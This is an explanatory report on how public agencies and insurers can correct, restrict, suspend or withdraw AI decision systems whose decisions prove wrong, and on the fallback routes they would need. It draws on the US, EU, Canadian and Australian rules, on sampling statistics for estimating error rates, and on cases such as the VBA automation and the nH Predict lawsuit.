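# Replacing an AI Decision System That Fails Review: Fallback Routes and Criteria for Withdrawal

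## What it means to replace an AI decision process

Public agencies, insurers, schools, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to do part of the work, such as picking out files for staff to examine. These decisions include whether a claim succeeds, which grade a student gets, whether a payment goes through and who gets an interview. People appeal against these decisions and organisations check them, so sooner or later someone finds that a system has decided a case wrongly.

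The organisation then has to settle how to give the applicant a correct decision, which the law may require, and whether the system should keep deciding other people's cases. Cancelling the wrong decision leaves the applicant without a decision and the system still in use. Switching the system off protects later applicants from its errors, but someone or something else must then decide their cases.

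Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a week, of which it refuses 1,500. The agency still has sixty caseworkers, who each have 30 hours a week for claims and take half an hour per claim. It has set a tolerance of 5% wrong decisions. A tolerance is an error rate or level of harm, fixed in advance, above which an organisation must act. If a claimant wins an appeal against a refusal, the agency can pay her within days. But it cannot tell from her case alone whether the system's error rate is above or below 5%, and next week's 10,000 claims are already arriving.

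### The process and the outcome

A decision process is all the steps from when a case arrives to when the decision takes effect. At the agency, this means receiving the form, gathering evidence, applying the rules, writing the letter and starting the payment. An AI system may perform one or all of these steps.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes full automation, where a system makes a decision about a client on its own, from partial automation, where it contributes to the decision. The contribution can be a score, a summary, a recommendation or one decision in a series, and it counts even when an officer makes the final decision. The definition also covers software other than AI. Software that follows fixed rules is included if it replaces or assists human judgement, but a program that only applies an age limit set out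 in a regulation is not. This wide definition is useful here because some of the best-documented failures involve rule-based software or statistical models rather than modern machine learning.

One of them comes from the US Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of people who died because of their military service. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), by the Department of Veterans Affairs' independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), describes how VBA automates these claims. Software scans the application and the death certificate, extracts data and applies rules that staff wrote beforehand. If a claim meets every rule, the software can grant it, authorise the payment and produce the letter without human involvement. It does not refuse claims, and those it cannot grant go to staff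 in Philadelphia, who decide them by hand.

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which pays weekly compensation to injured people, uses AI for a single step. According to News Wire's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), a large language model reads medical notes, scan results, letters from health providers and transcripts of calls with case managers, and flags claims that ACC might suspend. A case manager and then a clinical advisor look at each flagged file before anyone decides whether to suspend the claim. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) reports that staff had reviewed 2,117 flagged claims since June 2026 and that the tool had helped drive a sharp rise in suspensions.

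Replacement would mean quite different things in these two organisations. If ACC switched off its tool, the same people would still make the decisions, but ACC would need another way to choose which files to send them. If VBA switched off its software, it would have to replace every step from reading the evidence to producing the letter, though it already has an office that does this work.

When AI performs only one step, a mistake in that step may never lead to a wrong decision. A clinical advisor can look at a badly chosen file and leave the payments unchanged, though the review may still have given the claimant a bad few weeks. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that selects benefit claims for review, with staff making every decision. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness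 Lab that found only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. This figure doesn't measure the model's performance, but it gives an idea of how many people can go through a review that finds no error.

The outcome is the kind of decision that the organisation owes, such as a ruling on a claim, a grade, or an answer to a job application. A fallback route is another way of reaching the same kind of decision without relying on the AI output in question. A place in a queue or an invitation to apply again does not qualify, because neither is a decision of that kind. The fallback route may produce a different answer from the AI's, and it should do so where the AI was wrong.

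A fallback route staffed by people can also be unreliable. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that claims processors at the same agency made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases concerning a cut in a veteran's compensation, or about 34 percent. Those cases differ from survivors' claims, and the figure doesn't show whether staff or software is more accurate, but it is a reason to check the fallback as well as the system.

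### How a review finds a wrong decision

A review is any check that can find an AI decision wrong. There are four main kinds, and they catch different errors.

An appeal begins with the person concerned and deals with one case. It only catches errors that somebody notices and is willing to contest. At the invented agency, claimants with a refusal letter have a reason to appeal, but claimants who received money by mistake do not.

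In a sample audit, reviewers draw past decisions, preferably at random, and check each one against the file. They can then estimate how often the system goes wrong across all its cases, including those nobody complained about.

Routine monitoring is the organisation's own continuing check on the system through refusal rates, complaints, successful appeals and regular quality checks, but it detects only what someone designed it to detect. VBA had a special quality checklist for automated decisions, which covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit. The checklist did not cover everything that the law requires in the letter to the survivor, and VBA's checks did not always catch the faults that inspectors later found in nearly every decision. VBA argued that this checklist should never be identical to the one for manual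 claims, because the manual one checks for variation between people that rule-based software does not have. That is a fair point about consistency, but a faulty rule will produce the same fault every time the software applies it.

In an outside investigation, a body that does not run the system, such as an inspectorate, a regulator or a court, examines it and may use the other methods to do so. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General sampled 160 of the roughly 8,100 automated grants that the Veterans Benefits Administration made between September 2023 and August 2024.

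The results of that investigation also show why an organisation has to define "wrong" before it counts errors. At least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. Most of these failed to list all the evidence, and many left out the findings in the claimant's favour, which bind later decision-makers. Yet the evidence supported most of the grants, and the inspectors estimated that at least 2 percent led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. The system therefore appears to have failed almost everywhere if defective paperwork counts as wrong, but the problem looks much smaller if only improper payments count. The true share of improper payments may well be higher than 2 percent, which is a cautious lower limit.

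A department can also change the standard its system must meet. In March 2025, the month the inspectors first briefed officials, the department removed a requirement for long written explanations from its manual. This ended one class of defect without any change to the software. The inspectors accepted that a short explanation is often enough, but noted that the software cannot identify the cases that need a longer one.

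For the invented agency, a wrong decision is a refusal that should have been a grant, or the reverse.

### From correcting one case to withdrawing the system

An organisation that finds a wrong decision by an AI system can respond, in order of increasing severity, by correcting the case, restricting the system, rolling it back, suspending it or withdrawing it.

Correcting the case means deciding it again by a fallback route and remedying the effects of the wrong decision, for instance by paying arrears. Every wrong decision calls for this, whatever else the organisation does, but correcting the case does not by itself change the system.

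Restriction keeps the AI system in use for some cases or tasks and removes it from others. The invented agency could let the system keep granting claims but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker, or it could stop using the system for one type of claim. *When Should Algorithms Resign* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes that organisations decide in advance when the AI's output should be unavailable, for example when the system is very uncertain, when a case lies outside its training data, or when the law requires real human involvement. The paper calls this "algorithmic resignation" and does not test whether such limits work. It also counts softer measures as resignation, such as a warning next to the output. A warning is weaker than a restriction because the caseworker still sees the AI's answer and may follow it.

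Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the same system. It works when an update introduced the fault, but not when the fault was there from the start. The latter appears to be the case at VBA, where an analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists as early as April 2020.

Suspension stops the use of the system temporarily, while withdrawal ends its part in the decision process with no planned return. The two look the same to staff and claimants on the day of the switch, but a suspension needs written conditions that the system must meet before it returns. Without them, a suspension can become a withdrawal that nobody decided on, or end as soon as the backlog becomes uncomfortable.

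The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising its guidance on AI risk. *Manage*, the part on responding to risks, includes bypassing, disengaging or deactivating a system or one of its components, temporarily or permanently. Grounds for doing so include that the risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance, that the organisation lacks the capacity to make the repair, that a repaired system would still not satisfy the law, or that no repair will be ready in time for an approaching risk. NIST also advises organisations to set criteria for putting an updated component back into use, and to retire components that cannot meet them. It cautions, however, that a system can perform in a way its owners did not intend without raising the risk to anyone.

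The ladder does not include repairing the system while it runs, although organisations often choose to do this, as VBA did. VBA told the inspectors that it was moving to a new platform and would make the necessary changes there, with a target date of 31 October 2026. The web page for VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* showed the recommendation to fix the automation as still open in August 2026, while the inspectors had closed the other two in July. A repair plan may be sensible, but it does not settle who or what should decide the claims that arrive before the repair is finished. The organisation still has to pick a place on the ladder for those claims, even if it picks the lowest.

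An agency need not try every milder response before a stronger one. A serious enough fault can justify suspending the system on the first day. But stronger responses require far more from the fallback. At the hypothetical agency, correcting one case takes a caseworker half an hour, while withdrawing the system means finding another way to decide 10,000 claims every week.

### A system that is down and a system that is wrong

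Most organisations have some plan for computer failures, but it helps less than one might expect when the computers are working and making bad decisions.

A cyber-attack on the UK benefits system in November 2026 is an example of the first situation, although the attack was on online services and no AI decision was at issue. Cybernews' *UK government’s benefits system taken offline after cyber incident* reports that the department took its systems offline as a precaution at 9 p.m. on a Thursday. By Friday it was clear without an audit that nobody could make a new claim for Universal Credit or Personal Independence Payment, two of the main UK benefits.

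In its public statement, DWP said that regular payments would continue, that staff would handle urgent cases by telephone, that it could backdate new claims where appropriate once services returned, and that it would not penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. It asked everyone else to wait and brought services back in phases. This was hard on people who needed money that week, but waiting was possible because a system that is off does not issue wrong decisions. The damage was mainly delay, and DWP knew when the delay had begun.

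Doubts about competence develop differently, as the VBA case shows. In April 2020 the analyst correctly reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VBA closed the report that month because it believed the decision and the letter together named enough documents to satisfy the law. The inspectors began work in October 2024 and briefed officials in March 2025, and VBA staff agreed that the evidence lists were deficient. The inspectors then reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. In March 2026 VBA's leadership replied in writing that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements", but promised to change the letters. Almost six years after the first report, the inspectors and VBA still disagreed about whether the automated decisions were lawful, and the system had kept granting claims throughout.

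An outage needs no proof, but someone with access to the files and a standard to judge them by has to show that a running system decides badly, and the organisation may dispute both the evidence and the standard. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version that took effect in April 2023, treats the two problems separately. It requires continuity plans for higher-impact systems "should the automated decision system be unavailable", and covers outcome monitoring and people's right to challenge a decision under other headings. A department could therefore meet the continuity requirement with a plan that applies only when the system stops running.

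A plan written for outages may not suit a faulty system. During an outage, staff can safely work from the system's last recommendations if they can access them, but when the recommendations themselves are in doubt, staff have to work without them. An outage also leaves a queue of undecided cases, whereas a faulty system leaves decided cases, with the wrong decisions mixed in among the right ones.

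Caseworkers at the invented agency would notice immediately if its system crashed, but not if it started refusing people who qualify, because letters would still go out on time and the queue would stay short. Claimants would be the first people in a position to notice the errors, but a claimant who is refused usually cannot tell whether the system made a mistake or she did not qualify.

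## What laws and official guidance require

Where an organisation operates and what kind of body it is determine whether it must stop a system whose decisions it doubts, and whether it should already have another way to decide the cases. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the main texts are instructions and standards that governments wrote for their own departments. The European Union and the United Kingdom have laws that also bind companies.

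### Duties to stop a system

The US government gives the most direct instruction to stop. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), set minimum safeguards for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI and gave the agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put them in place. Russell Vought issued it as head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies.

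Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit, work or public services. AI can be high-impact even if a human approves the decision. The memo presumes that systems used to rule on federal benefits, detect benefit fraud or screen applicants for federal jobs are high-impact.

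The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. If a high-impact use does not meet them, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. The memorandum does not define "safely" or specify who should decide the cases afterwards.

This duty applies when safeguards are missing, whether or not the system's decisions are wrong. M-25-21 also requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level" until they have fixed the problem, and they must discontinue the AI if they cannot adequately reduce the risk. But each agency must decide for itself what level is appropriate. If an agency had all its documents in order but its system wrongly refused one claim in ten, its officials could still disagree about whether they had to switch it off.

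The duty also has several exceptions. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. The software that grants survivors' claims at the Veterans Benefits Administration, or at least the part that applies the rules, may therefore fall outside the definition. Canada's directive, by contrast, explicitly covers rule-based systems.

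The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Under the second ground, an agency that no longer has anyone who can decide claims by hand could argue that switching off the system would halt its work, and so use its lack of a fallback to justify keeping a non-compliant system running.

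The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still justified. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, or state that it has none, as far as law and government policy allow. M-25-21 does not require an agency to announce that it has stopped a system, although the change may appear in the agency's annual public list of its AI uses. The memorandum also gives the public no rights, so a claimant who is refused cannot rely on it to have a system switched off.

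The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will also bind private companies. Article 26 covers organisations that use high-risk AI, a category that includes many systems for deciding on benefits, credit, school admissions and job applications. If such an organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A pattern of wrong refusals to disabled claimants could well meet that test, though a single wrong refusal will not always do so.

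Article 20 puts a separate duty on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. A provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. An employer or a bank could therefore lose a system because of its supplier's decision, even if it has found nothing wrong with the system. The Act doesn't require the customer to have another way of making decisions ready if this happens.

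These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026. According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission proposed tying their start to the availability of standards and guidelines rather than a fixed date. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

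In the United States, private companies can use NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and its playbook. The passage on removing systems, Manage 2.4, lists five situations in which removal may be necessary: the four in the previous section (excessive risk, no capacity to repair, a repair that does not meet legal requirements, and no repair in time) and the end of a system's lifetime.

Elsewhere the playbook simply recommends decommissioning systems that exceed the tolerance. This wording may change, since NIST will update the playbook after it revises the framework.

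Under the M-25-21 waiver, an agency can use the disruption a shutdown would cause as a reason to keep a system, whereas one of NIST's grounds for removing a system is that the organisation cannot repair it. Both can apply to the same agency at once, for example one that depends on a supplier's system, cannot change it and has no staff to replace it.

### Duties to have a fallback

Canada's directive has the clearest requirement to plan for losing the system. It sorts automated systems into four impact levels, from level I, where decisions have brief, reversible effects, to level IV, where the effects are irreversible and perpetual. The 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires recovery strategies and continuity plans at level IV but not at level I. As the previous section explained, these plans only have to cover a system that is unavailable.

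At the higher levels, the same text requires a human to make the final decision. This requirement may help more than the continuity plan, because a department that complies has people with the authority to decide the cases. But there may be too few of them, or they may be unable to decide without the system's assessment.

Canada's directive may no longer contain the continuity clause. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Government of Canada draft from November 2024, removed it. The draft added a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides of the system, and to use these records to find and correct problems. It also required routes of appeal to be timely, effective and easy to use. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists the main improvements, which include stronger testing and monitoring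 and more accountability for senior officials, but continuity is not on the list.

Removing the clause would not necessarily have weakened the rules on outages, since it already referred departments to a separate directive on security. The draft arguably improved the rules for faulty systems. Records of how often and why staff override a system are good evidence of where it goes wrong, and departments would have had to act on that evidence even while the system was running. But "corrective action" could mean anything from retraining the model to withdrawing it, and the draft did not require departments to prepare another way to decide cases in the meantime.

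The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) requires departments to have business continuity plans that keep critical systems running during disruptions, and to test those plans. These requirements again mainly protect against outages. Such a plan might restore a faulty model from a backup, but the model would still wrongly refuse the same people.

*Statement 36* of the Digital Transformation Agency's standard recommends, but does not require, that a department be able to roll back a faulty version to the last stable one. Rollback should be automatic for critical failures that the department has defined in advance. For any other failure, a person has to analyse the problem and decide what to do. Software can easily detect a crash or a sudden rise in response times, but someone usually has to read the file to discover that a refusal was unjustified.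 A department that relies on automatic rollback will therefore miss most wrong decisions.

To roll back, a department also needs an earlier version of the system. Australian departments must introduce new versions in phases, for example by sending some cases to the new version and the rest to the old one. This keeps the old version working for a while. The Canadian draft required departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of their software.

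The Australian standard comes closest to requiring a fallback in its rules on retirement. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires a department that decommissions a system to analyse the effects on its work and on the people who depend on it, and to identify any alternatives needed to maintain the service. The department must also tell staff, partners and users when and why the system is being retired, and what will be available instead. A department has time to do this when it retires a system at the end of a contract, but if a review shows that a system should stop deciding claims within days, the analysis will help only if the department has already done it.

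The Digital Transformation Agency's *Technical standard for government's use of artificial intelligence* says that departments must satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard. But when the standard came out in July 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) only encouraged departments to begin applying it.

In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. An agent in a benefits office might request missing documents, update the claimant's record and start the payment. Stopping an agent is harder than stopping a model that only returns a score, because the agent may be halfway through a task when someone intervenes.

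The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* requires fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks and redundant checks, and minimum technical requirements for kill switches. The agency also says that when departments retire an agent, they must shut down its processes, decommission its memory, and remove or repurpose its tools. Otherwise an agent that staff believe they have withdrawn could keep its access to other systems.

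The Digital Transformation Agency says these controls aim to halt the system quickly, contain the harm and restore "the last known safe state". That is a state of the software, so restoring it will not take back a refusal letter or payment that has already gone out. The addendum addresses this risk in advance by requiring the agency's model of human oversight, in which people can intervene before irreversible or high-risk actions. It also provides for fallbacks, but those described in the agency's monitoring rules let an AI agent continue its work when a technical call to another tool fails. They do not provide another way to decide a claim.

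The American and European texts also mostly rely on the idea of a fail-safe. Vought required one for high-impact AI "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", to minimise the risk of significant harm. A limit on the size of automatic payments might qualify. It would stop the worst errors, but claims above the limit would still need a decision.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state, and to let the person in charge disregard or reverse an output. Article 15 lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust but does not require them. An industrial robot is in a safe state once it stops moving, because it can do no harm, but a benefits system that stops leaves people without a ruling on their claims, and some may be unable to pay their rent in the meantime.

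A US agency could still use M-25-21 to plan a fallback, because the memorandum requires an impact assessment before the agency introduces a high-impact system. The assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process and consider the effects of both using and not using AI. A careful assessment would describe how the agency decides cases without the system, how many it can handle and how often it gets them wrong. The agency would then need to keep that process running after the launch, which the memorandum does not require. NIST also advises organisations to consider non-automated methods and to review their plans for redundant or backup systems regularly.

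### The right to a human decision

Some rules let people affected by a decision have a human make it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) lists loan assessments and aptitude tests for job applicants as typical uses of automated decision-making.

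The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, as it often will for a benefits agency, that law must itself contain suitable safeguards.

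The word "solely" limits this right a good deal. The right may not help someone whose caseworker followed the AI's recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. An organisation therefore can't be sure of avoiding Article 22 just because a person or another company makes the final decision.

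The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's own version of Article 22. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when no person played a meaningful part in making it. The new rules allow such decisions more freely than the old ones did, with tighter limits where they involve sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must still tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator published draft guidance on applying these rules, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026).

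M-25-21 similarly requires US agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative effects, "when appropriate". Agencies may use their existing appeals process for this. Unlike Article 22, the provision is not limited to fully automated decisions.

These rights require an organisation to keep some people who can decide cases, but far fewer than it would need to replace the system. The invented agency's sixty caseworkers have 1,800 hours a week between them. If all 1,500 refused claimants asked for a human decision, at half an hour each, the caseworkers would need 750 hours. Deciding all 10,000 claims without the system would take 5,000 hours. The agency could therefore give a human decision to every refused claimant who wants one, but if it switched the system off, most of its claims would go undecided.

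Like any appeal, these rights help only the people who use them.

### What organisations have to settle themselves

The table compares the texts on the two duties.

| Text | Fallback | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A fail-safe where practicable; human review and appeal for individuals | Yes, if a high-impact use lacks the safeguards and has no waiver; agencies also need a plan to stop AI that performs poorly |
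| NIST playbook (voluntary) | Recommends backup systems and considering methods without AI | Recommends removing systems that exceed the organisation's tolerance |
| Canada's directive, 2023 text | Continuity plans at higher impact levels, for a system that is unavailable | No specific duty |
| Australia's technical standard | Continuity plans for disruptions; alternatives when a department retires a system; rollback recommended | No general duty; rules on how to retire a system |
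| EU AI Act (high-risk rules not yet in force) | Backup plans optional | Users must suspend a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights; providers must correct or remove one that breaks the Act |
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK's replacement | Human intervention for individuals | No duty triggered by an error rate; an unlawful use of automated decisions must still end |

None of these texts sets an error rate at which an organisation must stop using a system, unlike some bank rules, which set numerical thresholds for the performance of risk models. The figures in M-25-21, such as 365 days for compliance and 30 days for reporting a waiver, are administrative deadlines.

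There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out. These texts cover systems with very different uses, and an error rate that is tolerable when software selects files for staff to examine may be far too high when it refuses people money. A single figure could also encourage organisations to define errors narrowly, for instance by counting improper payments but not faulty paperwork.

A regulator that doesn't want to set a numerical limit could require each organisation to choose one before launch and write down what it will do when the system exceeds it. The Australian standard partly does this. It requires departments to monitor performance against measures they have defined in advance, and recommends setting thresholds that trigger an alert. An alert prompts staff to look at the problem, but they still have to decide whether the system should continue. NIST's guidance is closer to such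 a requirement because it recommends thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, but organisations are free to ignore it.

None of these texts sets a 5% tolerance, so the invented agency's figure is its own choice. For the figure to have consequences, the agency has to specify how many cases reviewers must check before concluding that the system has exceeded 5%, and who will decide the claims once it has.

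## What a wrong decision shows about the system

When an appeal overturns an AI system's refusal, the agency knows that the system got one case wrong. To judge whether the system is fit to decide next week's 10,000 claims, the agency also needs to know why it went wrong and how often that happens. It makes sense to look for the cause first, because a single case can prove some kinds of fault but gives very little evidence about others.

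### Finding the cause

Suppose the invented agency's system refused a claimant because it calculated that her income was too high, and she won her appeal. There are five likely explanations.

The system may have had incorrect input. If her employer reported a monthly wage as a weekly one, the refusal was correct given the figures in the file, and a caseworker might have made the same mistake. Reviewers can test this by correcting the wage and running the case again. If the system then grants the claim, the agency should look at how it collects wage data. The agency should also ask whether a caseworker would have noticed that the wage was implausible, because a system that doesn't check its input for implausible values can repeat such a mistake thousands of times.

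The system may have applied an unlawful rule, for example by counting a disability allowance as income when the law exempts it. One case is enough to prove this, because the system will treat everyone with that allowance the same way. The agency can count the people affected by searching its records for the allowance, so it doesn't need a sample. The incomplete evidence lists at the Veterans Benefits Administration were a fault of this type.

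The case may have been outside the system's range. Perhaps the claimant earned part of her income abroad and sent payslips of a kind nobody had used in training or testing. Her case shows that the system can fail to recognise such a claim and so not pass it to a caseworker, but it does not show how the system performs on ordinary claims.

If the information was correct, the rule was lawful and the case was ordinary, the cause is probably a model error, such as misreading a clear payslip. Every statistical model and every caseworker makes some errors, so one example is weak evidence that the system is incompetent. Reviewers can learn a little more by running the case several times, because some models, including large language models, can give different answers to the same input. But only a sample of cases will show how often the system makes such errors.

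Finally, the appeal may reflect a reasonable disagreement. Some laws require judgement, such as whether an illness prevents someone from working, and two competent people can read the same medical report differently. The agency can give the file to several experienced caseworkers without telling them the result. If they disagree, it should record the case separately from clear errors. The agency should decide how to count such cases before it sees any results, so that managers who want to keep the system can't explain away its errors as differences of opinion.

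Whether a wrong decision is classed as a model error or a bad input depends on which step the AI performs. A misread payslip is a model error if the AI reads payslips, but a bad input if another program reads them and the AI only decides the claim. The claimant gets the wrong answer either way, so the agency should count the error against the decision process even if the AI did not cause it.

### Estimating the error rate

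To estimate the error rate, reviewers at the agency draw 500 decisions at random and find that 30 are wrong. That is 6%, above the agency's tolerance of 5%. However, another random sample of 500 could have contained more or fewer errors, so the agency also needs to know how far 6% could be from the true rate.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval. The standard error, which measures how much results typically vary between samples, is the square root of 0.06 × 0.94 / 500, or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The Wilson method, which adjusts the interval for small percentages, gives about 4.2% to 8.4%. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Because this interval includes 5%, the sample doesn't settle whether the system has exceeded that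 rate.

If reviewers instead checked 2,000 decisions and found 120 errors, the estimate would still be 6%, but the interval would be about 5.0% to 7.1%, and its lower end would be just above the tolerance. Quadrupling the sample only halves the width of the interval. It also increases the checking time from 250 hours to 1,000, and 1,000 hours is more than half of the caseworkers' time for a week.

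The agency needs a sample this large only when the true error rate is close to the tolerance. If 20 of 200 decisions were wrong, the interval would be about 6.6% to 14.9%, which is clearly above the tolerance.

If an agency compares only a sample's error rate with the rate it tolerates, chance will often mislead it. A system with a true error rate of exactly 5% would show more than 5% in almost half of all samples of 500. The agency chooses in its suspension criteria whether to act on a probable breach or wait for a clearer one.

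The calculation assumes that every decision had the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone had complained about it. It also applies only to the system version and period that the reviewers sampled, so a good result for March is weak evidence about a model that the supplier updated in April.

The overall rate can also hide a serious problem with refusals. The agency refuses 15% of claims, so a random sample of 500 should contain about 75 refusals and 425 grants. If 20 of the 30 errors were wrong refusals, about 27% of the refusals would be wrong, compared with only 2.4% of the grants. The interval for refusals is wide, at about 18% to 38%, but even the lower end would alarm most people. An agency that is especially concerned about wrong refusals should draw a separate, larger sample of refusals.

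### Why appeals mislead

Finding errors through appeals takes the agency less work than checking a sample, because claimants bring the errors to it. Suppose that 30 of the 1,500 people refused in one week appeal, and 27 of them win. That 90% success rate might suggest that the system gets nine out of ten refusals wrong.

But the agency knows only that 27 of its 1,500 refusals, or 1.8%, were wrong. Three people lost their appeals, and nobody has tested the other 1,470 refusals. If the appeal decisions were right, the number of wrong refusals that week could be anywhere from 27 to 1,497.

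People who appeal are probably not typical of everyone refused. Those with a strong case or a good adviser are more likely to appeal, which pushes the success rate of appeals above the error rate among all refusals. But some people with excellent cases are too ill or discouraged to appeal, so the absence of an appeal isn't evidence that a refusal was right. Claimants may also win because they bring new evidence that neither the system nor a caseworker had at the time of the decision.

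Appeals are still useful for finding the causes of wrong decisions. If 20 of the 27 successful appeals concern the same disability allowance, the agency has probably found an unlawful rule, and it can act on that without knowing the overall error rate.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

A US lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, shows how easily people confuse a reversal rate with an error rate. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide older Americans' public health cover. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool nH Predict for patients who need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

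The plaintiffs are patients and the estates of deceased patients. They allege that the company used nH Predict instead of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that it knew the tool had a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that this figure recently spread on social media as breaking news. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90% of refusals were reversed on appeal. They make that claim "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but can't yet prove it.

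The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, known reversals would be about 0.18% of all refusals, and almost every refusal would be untested. That might be a serious failure of the appeals system, but it would not show that nine in ten refusals were wrong.

The 0.2% figure also doesn't measure how often Medicare Advantage patients appeal. In a footnote, the plaintiffs attribute it to a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare.

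In June 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published better data in a review of 19 insurers, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The review covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, far more than 0.2%, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. For refusals issued by naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97%. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that UnitedHealth itself reversed 99.7% of the refusals appealed to it.

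Out of every 100 refusals, patients appealed about 18 and insurers reversed about 17. This is much stronger evidence of a problem than the 1.8% in the invented example, but it doesn't give the error rate for all refusals, because nobody tested the other 82 on appeal.

An insurer may reverse a refusal without having made an error. The health-policy organisation KFF gives one reason in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). If an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a ruling against the insurer would hurt its public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to reverse the refusal. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many refusals result from faulty paperwork, such as incorrect information from doctors. Once the paperwork is corrected, the insurer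 could reverse a refusal that was reasonable given the original file.

The figures still matter despite these explanations. A 99.7% reversal rate means that UnitedHealth defended almost none of the refusals that patients challenged. Either most of those refusals were wrong, or the company had little interest in finding out whether they were right. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, but its investigators said they could not tell from their data which refusals were inappropriate.

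The error rate for these refusals, whatever it is, might not be evidence about nH Predict at all. The company says in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that care coordinators have not used the tool for any part of their admission reviews since May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data. It also says that only physicians refuse care, and that they assess each patient against Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators, who are usually nurses or therapists, can approve care but not refuse it.

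The company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to be in a facility. So the tool could affect when a patient faces a possible refusal, even if every physician ignores its prediction. To measure its effect, an investigator would have to look at the timing of reviews as well as the refusals.

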